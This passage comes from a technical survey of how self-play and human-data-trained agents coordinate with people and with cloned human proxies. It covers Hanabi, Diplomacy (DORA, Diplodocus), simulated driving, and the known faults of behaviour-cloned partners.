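| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The other-play agents in this table used a newer program than the original ones and scored much higher with one another, at 21.77 points, but they scored only 8.55 with the clone. Most had learned to mark playable cards with rank hints, whereas the clone used both colour and rank hints. Compared with these agents, the grounded agent scored lower in self-play and cross-play but five points higher with the clone. High cross-play scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with people.

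### Why an agent without human data leads

Dizdarević and colleagues used level 4 of off-belief learning in their challenge. It scored 21.04, which is between 1.72 and 3.96 points below a best response, since a best response must score between 22.76 and 25.

One likely reason is that its conventions resemble those of the players on hanab.live. Fukushima and Puphal compared expected and actual failure rates for off-belief agents and for human games from the site. For cards played immediately after a colour hint, the two rates differed by 1.0 percentage point at level 1, 40.3 at level 5 and 40.9 for people. The level 5 agents and the people had both come to treat a colour hint as a sign that the card was playable. The agents learned this without human games, so the convention probably follows from the game itself, as players have good reason to tell each other about useful cards.

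Unlike people, the off-belief agents almost never used the *finesse*, in which a player hints at one card to get another player to play a different one. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be unable to express finesses, because a hint can have only the meaning that the previous level's policy gave it. Hu and colleagues add that their method does not capture people's predictable discard order or their ability to develop new conventions during a game.

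The self-play agent and the clone-trained agent had the same type of network, the same settings and the same amount of training, so their scores are the cleanest comparison in the challenge. Training with a clone of 1,000 human games, instead of a copy of the agent, raised the score from 10.16 to 19.41. This made up between 62% and 73% of the self-play agent's shortfall, even though the clone scored only 2.12 with the proxies. The ranking therefore doesn't show that human data is of little use.

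The comparison with off-belief learning is harder to interpret. Dizdarević and colleagues used an already trained off-belief agent whose network remembers earlier moves, while their clone-trained agent had no such memory, so some of the 1.63-point gap may come from the networks. More data also helped, since the agent trained with a clone of all the games scored 22.59, more than off-belief learning. But that clone learned from the same games as the proxies, so the agent had in effect trained with a partner very similar to those it was tested with.

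Fictitious Co-Play did better than clone training in Overcooked but much worse in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues used a larger pool than the original, with 36 self-play agents at four stages of training each, though they had the resources for only one run of the final agent. They suggest that training with a population may not be enough in a game with hidden information. A plausible cause is that there are vastly more ways to assign meanings to hints than to go round a corridor in Overcooked. A cook can go in only two directions, so a modest pool will include both, but a pool of 36 self-play agents is unlikely to include anything close to the H-Group conventions.

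The challenge also has an optional test in which agents predict people's moves in unseen games. It is scored by cross-entropy, which is lower when an agent gives more probability to the moves people made. In the two-player setting, the small-data clone had the best prediction result of any entrant, 0.86, but the lowest score in games with the proxies. The clone-trained agent had a far worse prediction result, 10.82, but came second in the games. Imitating people and playing well with them are evidently different skills, at least when the team can lose a life through a single mistaken play.

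### Three players and a language model

With three players, the small-data clone refined with the penalty beat the clone-trained agent, the reverse of the two-player result. The most likely explanation is that the clone used for training was weaker with three players. It learned from only 1,000 games, and even the clones fitted to all 46,525 three-player games scored zero in about 70% of their games. The agent trained with a clone fitted to all the games also scored two points below the proxies with three players, though it almost matched them with two.

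Self-play did badly again, falling short by at least $20.86 - 6.34 = 14.52$ points. Dizdarević and colleagues did not test off-belief learning because they had no trained three-player agent. Hu and colleagues had tried the method with a three-player clone from Board Game Arena, where its best level scored 14.09 and other-play scored 12.18. This lead of about two points is much smaller than the eight-point lead in the two-player game, so off-belief learning might not have dominated the three-player challenge either.

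DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, had the highest three-player score among the entrants without any special training in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues described the rules and the current state of the game to it in words. Adding a summary of the basic H-Group conventions raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91 but made almost no difference with three players.

With three players, the model's 0.59-point lead over the refined small-data clone is not reliable. Scores between 0 and 25 can have a standard deviation of up to 12.5, so the average of 100 games can have a standard error of up to 1.25 points. The published three-player instructions also swap the real limits, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives, although later lines state them correctly. This may have lowered the model's scores. The model is from early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide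 to what newer language models can do.

### One community's conventions

All the human games in the challenge come from players who learned the same family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this leaves plenty of variety, because players combine the H-Group system's techniques differently according to their skill. Fukushima and Puphal are more cautious and describe games from hanab.live as taught play, not typical human play. Their sample of 425 two-player games from the site, which covers all skill levels, averaged 18.52 points, compared with 23.37 for the released two-player games. They also found that clones of these players lose some distinctively human conventions, so the clones may represent even this community imperfectly.

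The Board Game Arena clone offers a partial check because its data come from a different website. With both sets of players, off-belief learning beat other-play, which beat self-play. The clone-trained agent and Fictitious Co-Play were tested with only one set.

Because of the shared conventions, an agent can also do well in the challenge without being good at working with strangers. The H-Group rules are public, so a designer could build them into an agent. That agent would probably score well with the proxies, but it could still confuse someone who learned Hanabi at home and doesn't know what the chop is.

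## Self-play agents among human-like players in Diplomacy and driving

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all the players share one score, but people's interests usually overlap only in part. Researchers have run versions of the pairing test in two settings with this partial overlap, the board game Diplomacy and simulated road traffic. In both, self-play agents did worse among human-like players than other agents did. The loss was large in Diplomacy and ranged from slight to large in driving, depending on how the driving agents trained.

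### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a war game for seven players on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all the moves happen at once. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. In the *no-press* version the players can't talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves.

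The need to coordinate moves in Diplomacy creates conventions. Suppose two players would both gain by attacking a third. One has to attack and the other has to support, and the support order must match the attack exactly. If both order support, nobody attacks. Either division of roles works, but only if both players choose the same one.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders, too many to compare, so on each turn DORA uses one neural network to suggest promising orders for every player. It then tries small changes to those orders and calculates an approximate equilibrium among the resulting options. A second network estimates how well each player will do from the next position.

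DORA was first tested on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the map and the rules but leaves no room for alliances. Top human players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the official games, but it still won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction that reduces the effect of luck. However, another program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games, so training had not found the unbeatable policy that must exist under the minimax theorem.

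In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues pitted one agent against six copies of another. They used three agents based on human play. DipNet, introduced in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), learned from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot also learned from human games, but looks one turn ahead before choosing its orders. The third, called the "human-start agent" here, began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, but during training it still took its candidate orders from the human-trained network. The table shows the single agent's average score, in percent.

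| Single agent | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SearchBot | 49.4 | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 22.8 | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-start agent | 45.6 | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

If nobody wins outright, a player with $C_i$ supply centres scores $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$, so the seven scores add up to 1. Equal players average one seventh each, or 14.3%. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

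The raw gap between self-play and mixed games is not useful here, because seven copies of any agent average 14.3% however well they play. DORA scored 22.8% with six DipNets, more than with six copies of itself, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same six opponents. Apart from sampling error, DORA therefore fell at least 26.6 percentage points short of the best achievable score. Among six SearchBots, its shortfall was at least 25.3 points, because the human-start agent scored 36.3% there.

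A shortfall this large could come from weak play or from unfamiliar conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a second DORA from a different random starting point. Each agent scored badly when it played among six copies of the other, at 7.5% and 3.2%. The same program produced both agents, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain both results. They had probably settled on different ways of playing, as self-play agents do in the lever game, though two runs are limited evidence.

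### Diplodocus and its model of human players

Human games can give self-play a better starting point, but the agent may drift away from it, as a Hanabi clone did when Dizdarević and colleagues refined it without a penalty. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes a remedy by the four researchers behind DORA and four colleagues. Their agent, Diplodocus, trains much as DORA does, except that each player in the simulated games pays a penalty for departing from a fixed clone of human play, $\tau$. Player $i$ maximizes

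$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the penalty used to build the Hanabi proxies, with the two policies in the opposite order. If $Q(a)$ is the average value of action $a$ against the other players, the calculation approaches

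$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose the clone makes its usual move 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, and the alternative would raise the player's expected score by 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the player chooses the alternative about 15% of the time. This rises to 94% with $\lambda = 0.01$, and with $\lambda = 0.0001$ the player practically always chooses the alternative.

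The Diplodocus team used this range to represent different kinds of people. During a game, the program draws $\lambda$ at random for each player from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so it models some players as sticking closely to human habits and others as mostly pursuing the score. After the first turn, Diplodocus uses the lowest value to choose its own orders. It therefore predicts human-like play from the others without having to imitate it.

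BRBot was the nearest equivalent of a clone-trained agent. It learned to play well among six players that behaved almost exactly like the clone. In games with a mixed group of earlier agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA. The team suggests that Diplodocus outscored BRBot because people make fewer terrible moves than the clone does, and because an agent that trains only with the clone can overfit to its quirks.

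The team then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Each agent played 50 games. To discourage collusion, the organisers paid people by the hour, not for their results.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
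| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The ranks come from a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the country each player received. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in their training penalties, which were stronger for Diplodocus-High.

DORA's result is respectable for an agent trained without human games, since an equal share is 14.3%. It still scored 14 points below Diplodocus-High, with a standard error of about 5 on the difference. Diplodocus-High's four-point lead over BRBot is well within the margin of error, and the team accepts that the tournament alone doesn't show which of the two is stronger or prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Human data clearly helped in play among people, but the evidence that the penalty works better than practice with a clone comes mainly from games with other programs.

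### Choosing a group's convention from a few observations

The idea of steering self-play with a little observed behaviour is older. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, considered an agent that trains in simulation and then joins a group with conventions of its own. The agent has a small set $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and the actions that group members took in them, too few to produce a good clone. The method adds an imitation term to the usual objective of self-play, so each simulated player $i$ maximizes

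$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}_i] + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

The key assumption is that the group is already in equilibrium, with every member playing a best response to the others. A few observations may then be enough to identify which equilibrium the group is in, even though they can't determine a whole policy. For example, if everyone must drive on the same side, seeing a few cars on the left shows which side to use, and self-play can learn the rest of the policy.

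One of their experiments was a traffic game in which ten agents travel around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reach and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty runs of ordinary self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and on the right. A new agent given 20 observed actions from a group, two per member, learned to drive on the side that group used. Cloning the same 20 actions did not produce a competent driver.

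A second experiment had many more possible conventions. A speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols, so there were at least $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ possible codes. Cloning was enough to train speakers, which only had to match landmarks to symbols, but it failed for listeners, which also had to navigate to the landmark. Observationally augmented self-play trained both successfully from relatively few observations.

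The observations can also lead agents to a better convention than self-play would find. In a version of the Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 point to whoever reaches it, and a stag is worth 5 to each player if both reach it together. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag, because an agent that hunts scores nothing while its partner gathers plants. With a moderate amount of data from partners that hunted, the new method often learned to hunt it.

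The groups in these experiments were made up of trained agents, so the assumption of equilibrium was easy to satisfy. People, however, make mistakes, and members of a group may follow different conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich also left cases where interests partly conflict to later research. Diplodocus partly addresses both problems, because its simulated players compete with one another and some of them follow human habits even when a better move is available.

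### Driving beside recordings of people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied a similar penalty to driving. Their simulator was based on recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In each nine-second scene, a car starts where the recorded car started and has to reach the place where that car ended up. It earns 1 point for arriving, and it disappears from the scene if it hits another vehicle or leaves the road.

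The researchers trained agents by self-play in 200 scenes. One version learned from the reward alone, while the other also received a small penalty for departing from a clone fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. They then tested both in 10,000 new scenes, first with the agent controlling every car, then with it controlling one random car while the others followed recordings of human driving. They also trained agents directly alongside recordings. The figures are percentages.

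| Agent | Reached goal, with copies | Reached goal, with recordings | Collided, with copies | Collided, with recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 85.7 | 67.4 | 8.9 | 27.3 |
| Self-play with human penalty | 86.7 | 76.3 | 6.4 | 14.7 |
| Trained beside recordings | 77.5 | 71.7 | 13.2 | 19.5 |
| Trained beside recordings, with human penalty | 76.5 | 72.7 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Clone | 49.2 | 44.0 | 14.1 | 14.4 |

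In the new scenes, replacing the copies with recorded drivers tripled the self-play agent's collision rate. The rise was steeper in the training scenes, where its rate went from 4.0% to 24.2%, while the rate for the agent with the human penalty went from 3.0% to 10.1%. The same change lowered the self-play agent's goal rate in the new scenes by 18.3 points. At least 8.9 of those points were avoidable, because the agent with the penalty had a goal rate that much higher among the same recordings.

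Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that self-play works better than training beside recordings, even when the test uses recordings. In that test, among agents trained with the penalty, the self-play agents did reach their goals more often. But agents trained beside recordings had fewer collisions, and without the penalty they also reached their goals more often.

The researchers acknowledge that the recordings have a serious limitation, because a recorded car, unlike a clone or a copy of the agent, can't respond to anything. If the agent brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it. An agent that repeats the original driver's path at the original speed will have few collisions, since the recorded people mostly avoided one another. The test therefore favours human-like timing and can count a harmless difference in pace as a failure to coordinate.

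A follow-up, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), suggests that pace matters a great deal. Ordinary self-play agents took roughly the same routes as people, but much faster. They finished their episodes in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for agents with a human penalty. Their positions differed from those of the recorded drivers by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel, but only 2.4 metres to the side.

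This time the researchers trained the agent on 20 billion steps of experience, more than 140 times as many as in 2024, and subtracted a point for colliding or leaving the road. They held the agent responsible only for collisions it caused, which excludes some of the crashes from behind.

| Agent | Collided, with copies | Collided, with recordings | At fault, with recordings | Left the road, with recordings | Completed the task safely, with recordings |
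|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| With 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| With 3 hours of human data | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

A penalty based on thirty minutes of human driving cut the agents' at-fault collision rate by two thirds. The agents left the road more often, though, so the share of tasks they completed safely hardly changed. The remaining at-fault collisions were also less dangerous, with 2.0% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without the penalty.

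Agents trained beside recordings caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of these tests, so most of the collisions behind the ordinary self-play agent's 2.1% rate were avoidable with those partners. They did worse than self-play agents trained with human data when every car was a copy of the same agent. They had only practised with cars that could not react, and a low collision rate with such cars is weak evidence of how an agent would perform in real traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues also ran tests with cars that follow a hand-written rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Those cars can slow down for the agent, but they keep to the centre of a lane and otherwise have no human habits.

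### Self-play driving without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent without human driving data, using self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in the GIGAFLOW simulator. The agent achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

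*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the agent drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in a self-play evaluation, where the other cars were copies of the agent. This figure corresponds to the self-play score in the pairing test, so it doesn't show that the agent can drive among people.

The better evidence comes from recorded real-world scenarios, where the agent beat the previous best system. The surrounding cars in a recorded scenario can only repeat what their drivers did or follow a program, so no person was adjusting to the agent, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe this as driving "amidst human drivers". The result shows that self-play without demonstrations can produce an agent that copes with human traffic patterns, but it doesn't show how people would respond to that agent.

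Agents trained without human data can still rely on human guidance. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms, along with random variation in the training conditions, to produce cautious and natural driving. Its designers put their knowledge of good driving into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their own agents only a simple reward for arriving safely and took that knowledge from recordings of human driving instead.

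*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce the approach. The attempt fell short of the original performance, but the researchers had made major changes to the training, such as using a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, instead of synthetic maps. The result therefore doesn't show whether an exact replication would work.

### Why the gap differs between Diplomacy and driving

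The results in Diplomacy show that a game's being zero-sum is a poor guide to whether self-play will carry over to people. The seven-player game is zero-sum, like the two-player game of France against Austria, because one player's gain is always a loss for the others combined. But two of the seven can gain at a third's expense, and they need a shared plan to do it. The number of players isn't decisive either, since self-play has worked very well in six-player poker, where players have far less reason to help one another.

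Drivers have separate destinations, but a crash harms everyone involved. When two cars meet, both benefit from any arrangement that keeps them apart. This is close to the shared reward in Overcooked, so the players' interests alone can't explain why losses were so much smaller in the recent driving experiments than in Diplomacy.

The number of workable conventions probably explains part of the difference. Diplomacy players can divide the roles in an attack in many ways, and the best choice changes every turn. The Waymo scenes allow far fewer conventions. Each car starts in a human driver's lane, with the same heading and destination as that driver, and the scene lasts only nine seconds, so an agent has little opportunity to settle on the wrong side of the road. It still has to learn how fast to go, how much distance to keep and when to give way, and the human penalty changed these habits.

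The amount and variety of training also differed. For agents trained without human data, replacing copies of the agent with recordings of human drivers raised the collision rate by 18 percentage points in the 2024 experiment, but by less than 2 in the 2026 one. The two experiments used different simulators, rewards and ways of choosing the test car, so we can't attribute the whole drop to longer training. Still, the drop is consistent with the Overcooked results, where agents that trained in a wider variety of kitchens played better with unfamiliar partners.

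More self-play did not have this effect in Diplomacy. The Diplodocus team found that agents without a penalty moved further from human play as training went on, even if they started from a clone. A driver that has practised in enough situations can avoid a car in an unexpected place without knowing why it is there. But a Diplomacy player has to match an ally's order exactly, and practice with copies of itself does not teach it which order a person would choose.

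## How closely cloned partners resemble people

Many of the scores so far come from games played with an imitation of a person. A fault in the imitation can raise or lower an agent's score. The gold standard doesn't correct for this, because it only estimates the best possible play with that same imitation. The known faults don't all shift scores in the same direction, so readers can't correct for them with a single adjustment.

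### Errors that build up in unfamiliar situations

A clone learns from situations that people reached while playing with other people. One move that no person would have made may put it in a situation the recordings don't cover, where its next move is little better than a guess. If a clone has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the situations covered by the recordings and never returns, the probability that it has not yet left after $t$ steps is $0.99^t$, which is 37% after 100 steps and less than 2% at the end of a 400-step game of Overcooked. Real clones sometimes recover, so this is a pessimistic case.

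The agent under test can also lead the clone into situations unlike those in the recordings of human play. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that reinforcement learning with a human model pushes an agent towards situations where the model's biases raise the score, and these may differ from the ones two people reach together. A self-play agent has had no chance to learn to seek out such situations, but its habits can still create unfamiliar ones. If it walks straight at the other cook and never gives way, the clone faces a partner unlike anyone in the recordings and may flounder where a person would improvise.

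This fault can make self-play agents look worse than they would with people. The gold-standard best-response agent trained with the proxy, so it could learn to keep the proxy in situations the proxy handles well. The points that self-play agents lose because of the fault therefore count towards their shortfall against the best-response agent.

### Clones that stand still

People did nothing at more than half of the time steps in the 2019 Overcooked recordings. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* suggests that the game moved too fast for people to act at every step. Clones trained on these recordings stay in one place most of the time.

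Carroll and colleagues dealt with this only through their rule that forces a random move when a clone is stuck. The later PECAN paper and the 2024 paper both kept that rule and also removed standing still from the clone's options. Clones built from the same recordings therefore either stand still too much or never choose to. Neither kind is a good model of people, who sometimes have to wait for a pot to finish or for the other cook to pass.

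A passive proxy favours agents that do everything themselves. This can matter for Albatross, the agent in the 2024 paper, because it adjusts its play to how close to optimal its partner seems. It estimates this from the partner's moves, on a scale where 0 means random play. When the partner has the shorter route for delivering a finished soup in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Albatross leaves the soup to a partner it rates highly and starts filling the other pot. If it rates the partner poorly, it fetches a dish and serves the soup itself.

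The researchers also fixed this rating at various values and paired Albatross with the clone. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the score was highest when the rating was close to the clone's estimated skill. The right amount of trust therefore depends on how active the clone is, which the researchers' repairs change. An agent that scores highest with a passive clone may be too quick to take over from a person.

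### Different people averaged into one

Behaviour cloning usually fits one model to the games of many players, so the clone can be inconsistent even when each player is consistent. For example, two players might play a game of ten rounds, earning a point each time they pull the same one of two levers. If half of all people always pull the left lever and the other half always pull the right, a clone fitted to all of them, with no memory of earlier rounds, will choose at random every time.

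| Agent | Average score with people | Average score with the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls the left lever | 5 | 5 |
| Guesses once, then copies the partner's last choice | 9.5 | 5 |

With people, the agent with the fixed habit scores 4.5 points less than the one that adapts. With the clone, no agent can average more than 5, and the agent with the fixed habit does no worse than the adaptive one. Averaging can therefore hide the reliance on arbitrary conventions that the pairing test is supposed to detect.

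Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, argue that current imitation methods fail to capture both the diversity of human behaviour and its dependence on what happened earlier. They treat a person's action $a$ in situation $s$ as depending on an unobserved intention $m$:

$$p(a \mid s) = \int p(a \mid s, m)\, p(m \mid s)\, dm$$

An ordinary clone learns only the left-hand side, so it can switch intentions at every step. Trivedi and colleagues' model generates an intention from its recent behaviour and keeps that intention for a fixed number of steps. In Overcooked, the model scored higher with human proxies than other kinds of clone did. That higher score isn't evidence that the model is more human, because a gold-standard agent also scores well with the proxies without resembling a person.

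*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives each simulated partner a hidden variable that represents its style, skill and speed. One network compresses a recorded game into a value of this variable, and a second network predicts the player's next action from that value and the game so far. During an agent's training, the program draws a new value for each episode, so the agent practises with a partner who keeps one style throughout a game and is replaced by a different partner in the next.

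Liang and colleagues also plotted the hidden values for human games and for games played by a single human proxy. The proxy's games covered only part of the area that the human games covered. Because the plot reduces many dimensions to two, it is more useful for illustrating the problem than for measuring it.

### A partner that never learns

The pairing test freezes the proxy, so it can't learn to work around an agent's habits as people did in Cramped Room. The agent may therefore score lower than it would with people. A frozen model that has a memory of the game can still respond to what its partner did earlier, but the 2019 clones had no such memory.

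Agents can also depend on the assumption that their partner won't change. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* gives an example in which Albatross and its partner each choose between two options. Both earn 4 points if they both choose option 1, and 2 points if they both choose option 2. If only Albatross chooses option 1, both get nothing, and if only its partner does, both get 1 point.

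The partner starts with option 2, then copies Albatross's previous choice each round. Albatross opens with option 1, takes the partner's choice as a sign of weak play and switches to option 2. From the third round on, both choose option 2. If Albatross had repeated option 1, the partner would have copied it, and both would have earned 4 points from the second round onwards.

Giving up on option 1 would have been the right decision with a frozen proxy that ignores what Albatross does. Pairings with such proxies therefore can't show whether an agent gives up too early on partners who would have adapted.

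### Quirks that the training clone and the proxy share

Fitting the training clone and the proxy to separate games keeps them from sharing the quirks of particular games, but both models still have the quirks of the cloning method.

The rule for freeing stuck clones could be one of these quirks. If an agent stays put in a narrow corridor, the training clone will stand still for a few steps and then make a random move, which may clear the way. Through reinforcement learning, the agent could learn to wait for that move. This strategy would work just as well with the proxy, but people don't make a random move after standing still for three steps. An agent could also learn to exploit the clones' long pauses or their lack of information about a second dish further away.

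Quirks that the training clone shares with the proxy raise the scores of clone-trained agents but not of self-play agents, which widens the difference that the test is often used to measure. The gold-standard agent can learn every quirk of the proxy, including those the training clone lacks, so part of its lead over other agents may be points that no agent could earn with a person.

Exploiting a clone's faults helps an agent less when it is tested with partners built another way, such as Knott and colleagues' hand-built planners. Those planners have their own faults, but an agent is less likely to have learned to exploit them by practising with a clone.

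### Starting the clone from a competent player

Yang and colleagues tested what happens when clones imitate people too poorly to be useful practice partners. They used a program in place of people, so they knew exactly what the clones should have learned. This simulated human chooses its next task, plans a route and takes the first step, but at each time step it has a 50% chance of doing nothing instead. The researchers based that rate on recordings of people.

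The researchers recorded the simulated human playing one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 small kitchens, then trained clones that had to play in any kitchen. These clones received the full state of the kitchen, described by 910 numbers, whereas the 2019 clones received a short list of useful facts. They tested the new clones in five further kitchens, chosen to range from easy to hard.

Ordinary clones scored zero in all five when paired with their own copies. They started the task but got stuck before delivering a soup. Yang and colleagues then started from what they call an *optimal behaviour prior*. They trained an agent by self-play across many kitchens and initialised the clone with its network, so the clone could already cook and only had to learn how the simulated human differed from an expert. In a second version, they froze every layer of the network except the last. The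 new clones' scores were much closer to the simulated human's.

The usual measure of fit, average cross-entropy loss (lower is better), did not show this improvement. In the test kitchens, the loss was 1.60 for the ordinary clones, 1.70 for clones with the prior and 1.61 for those with frozen layers. The ordinary clones' loss was low because they gave too much probability to waiting.

A simple calculation shows how uninformative these values are. Imagine a model that ignores the kitchen completely and always gives waiting a probability of 1/2 and each of the other five actions 1/10. Since the simulated human waits about half the time, this model's loss would be about

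$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 \approx 1.50,$$

which is lower than that of any of the three clones, assuming that the published losses use natural logarithms, as is usual. Yet some of those clones could cook and others couldn't.

Yang and colleagues next trained an agent to play well with each clone and tested it with the simulated human. All the agents started from the self-play agent's network. Those that practised with the ordinary clones ended up worse than the self-play agent, the reverse of the 2019 result. Those that practised with the improved clones scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes only narrowly. They also kept out of the simulated human's way, while the self-play agents often forced it to change course.

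The experiment shows that practice with a bad enough clone can be worse than using no human data. It is weaker evidence that the prior would help with real people, because the simulated human is a competent planner that pauses a lot, so starting from a competent planner was bound to suit it. Yang and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary runs with two other simulated humans, but these were also planners, although they chose some of their goals and moves less sensibly.

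A test partner that starts as a self-play agent may keep some of that agent's conventions, especially in situations that the human data rarely covers. Self-play agents with the same conventions would then score better with this partner than with people.

### Rare conventions that cloning can lose

Hanabi allows a more precise check, because researchers can compare a clone with people one convention at a time. Fukushima and Puphal do this with the *convention gap*, which compares the failures predicted from the literal hints and the visible cards with the failures that occurred. For a group of plays, it is

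$$\Delta = \text{average predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate},$$

measured in percentage points. For example, people sometimes play an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint that pointed to a different card. Taken literally, the hints imply that these plays should fail 69.6% of the time, but they failed 5.7% of the time, a gap of 63.9 points. This is the pattern that the finesse would produce.

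A partner who tends to hint at playable cards will produce a positive gap even if the players share no convention. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out within a group, so a gap near zero doesn't rule out a shared convention.

To find out what cloning preserves, Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the two-player human games that Dizdarević and colleagues had released. As a control, they trained a second clone on games by the level 5 off-belief agent, with the same network, settings and amount of data. They used only supervised learning and registered their predictions before training. Paired with a copy of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game, and the control scored zero in 97% of its games. They therefore had each clone play 500 games with the level 5 agent and measured only the clone's plays.

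The table shows convention gaps in percentage points. The "wider sample" is 425 games from hanab.live that cover all skill levels. The "released games" are the ones the clone learned from, plus 158 that the researchers held back to check the fit.

| Situation | People, wider sample | People, released games | Clone of people | Level 5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint pointed to a different card | +61.3 | +48.9 | −5.7 | +13.7 |
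| Rank hint pointed to a different card | +41.1 | +39.9 | −8.1 | +10.3 |
| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | +37.2 | −32.0 | +23.5 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | +35.3 | −17.6 | +18.3 |

The clone's value of −5.7 has a 95% interval from −21.6 to +12.9, so it is consistent with no gap. But cloning preserved the most common convention. When a colour hint pointed to the newest card and the clone played it at once, the clone's gap was +59.9 points, compared with +56.8 for the level 5 agent.

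The most likely explanation is a shortage of examples. Only 1.08% of plays in the released games fall in the table's first row, or roughly 430 examples in 1,700 games. The control experiment also suggests that more data would help, since the correlation between the level 5 agent's gaps and those of its clones rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000.

The choice of partner complicates the comparison, however. The people in the table played with other people, while the clone played with an agent that hardly ever uses the finesse. Even a perfect imitation of a person could mistake one of this agent's ordinary hints for a finesse.

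Fukushima and Puphal argue that the partner can't explain all of the −32.0 gap for unhinted newest cards in the clone of people, because the control clone's gap was +2.6 with the same partner. But the control clone was trained to imitate that partner, so it was less likely to misread it. A cleaner test would give the clone of people a set of positions from recorded human games and check whether it chooses the same cards as the people did.

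Fukushima and Puphal did not measure the proxies used in the Hanabi challenge, which learned from far more games and went through further training. Those proxies may have kept the finesse. If they lost it, agents that can't handle the finesse would score too highly in the challenge, possibly including the off-belief agent that ranked first.

### Partners with human reaction limits

Researchers can also make a partner more human without using recordings. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) trained artificial partners by reinforcement learning but gave them some of people's physical limits. They used a version of the video game Lunar Lander in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine, the other controls its side thrusters, and neither can land alone.

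Before each partner began training, the program drew its limits at random from ranges based on research on people.

- It receives what happens on screen with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds on average to have an effect.
- After acting, it can't start another action for 120 to 150 milliseconds on average.
- Each press lasts at least 80 milliseconds.
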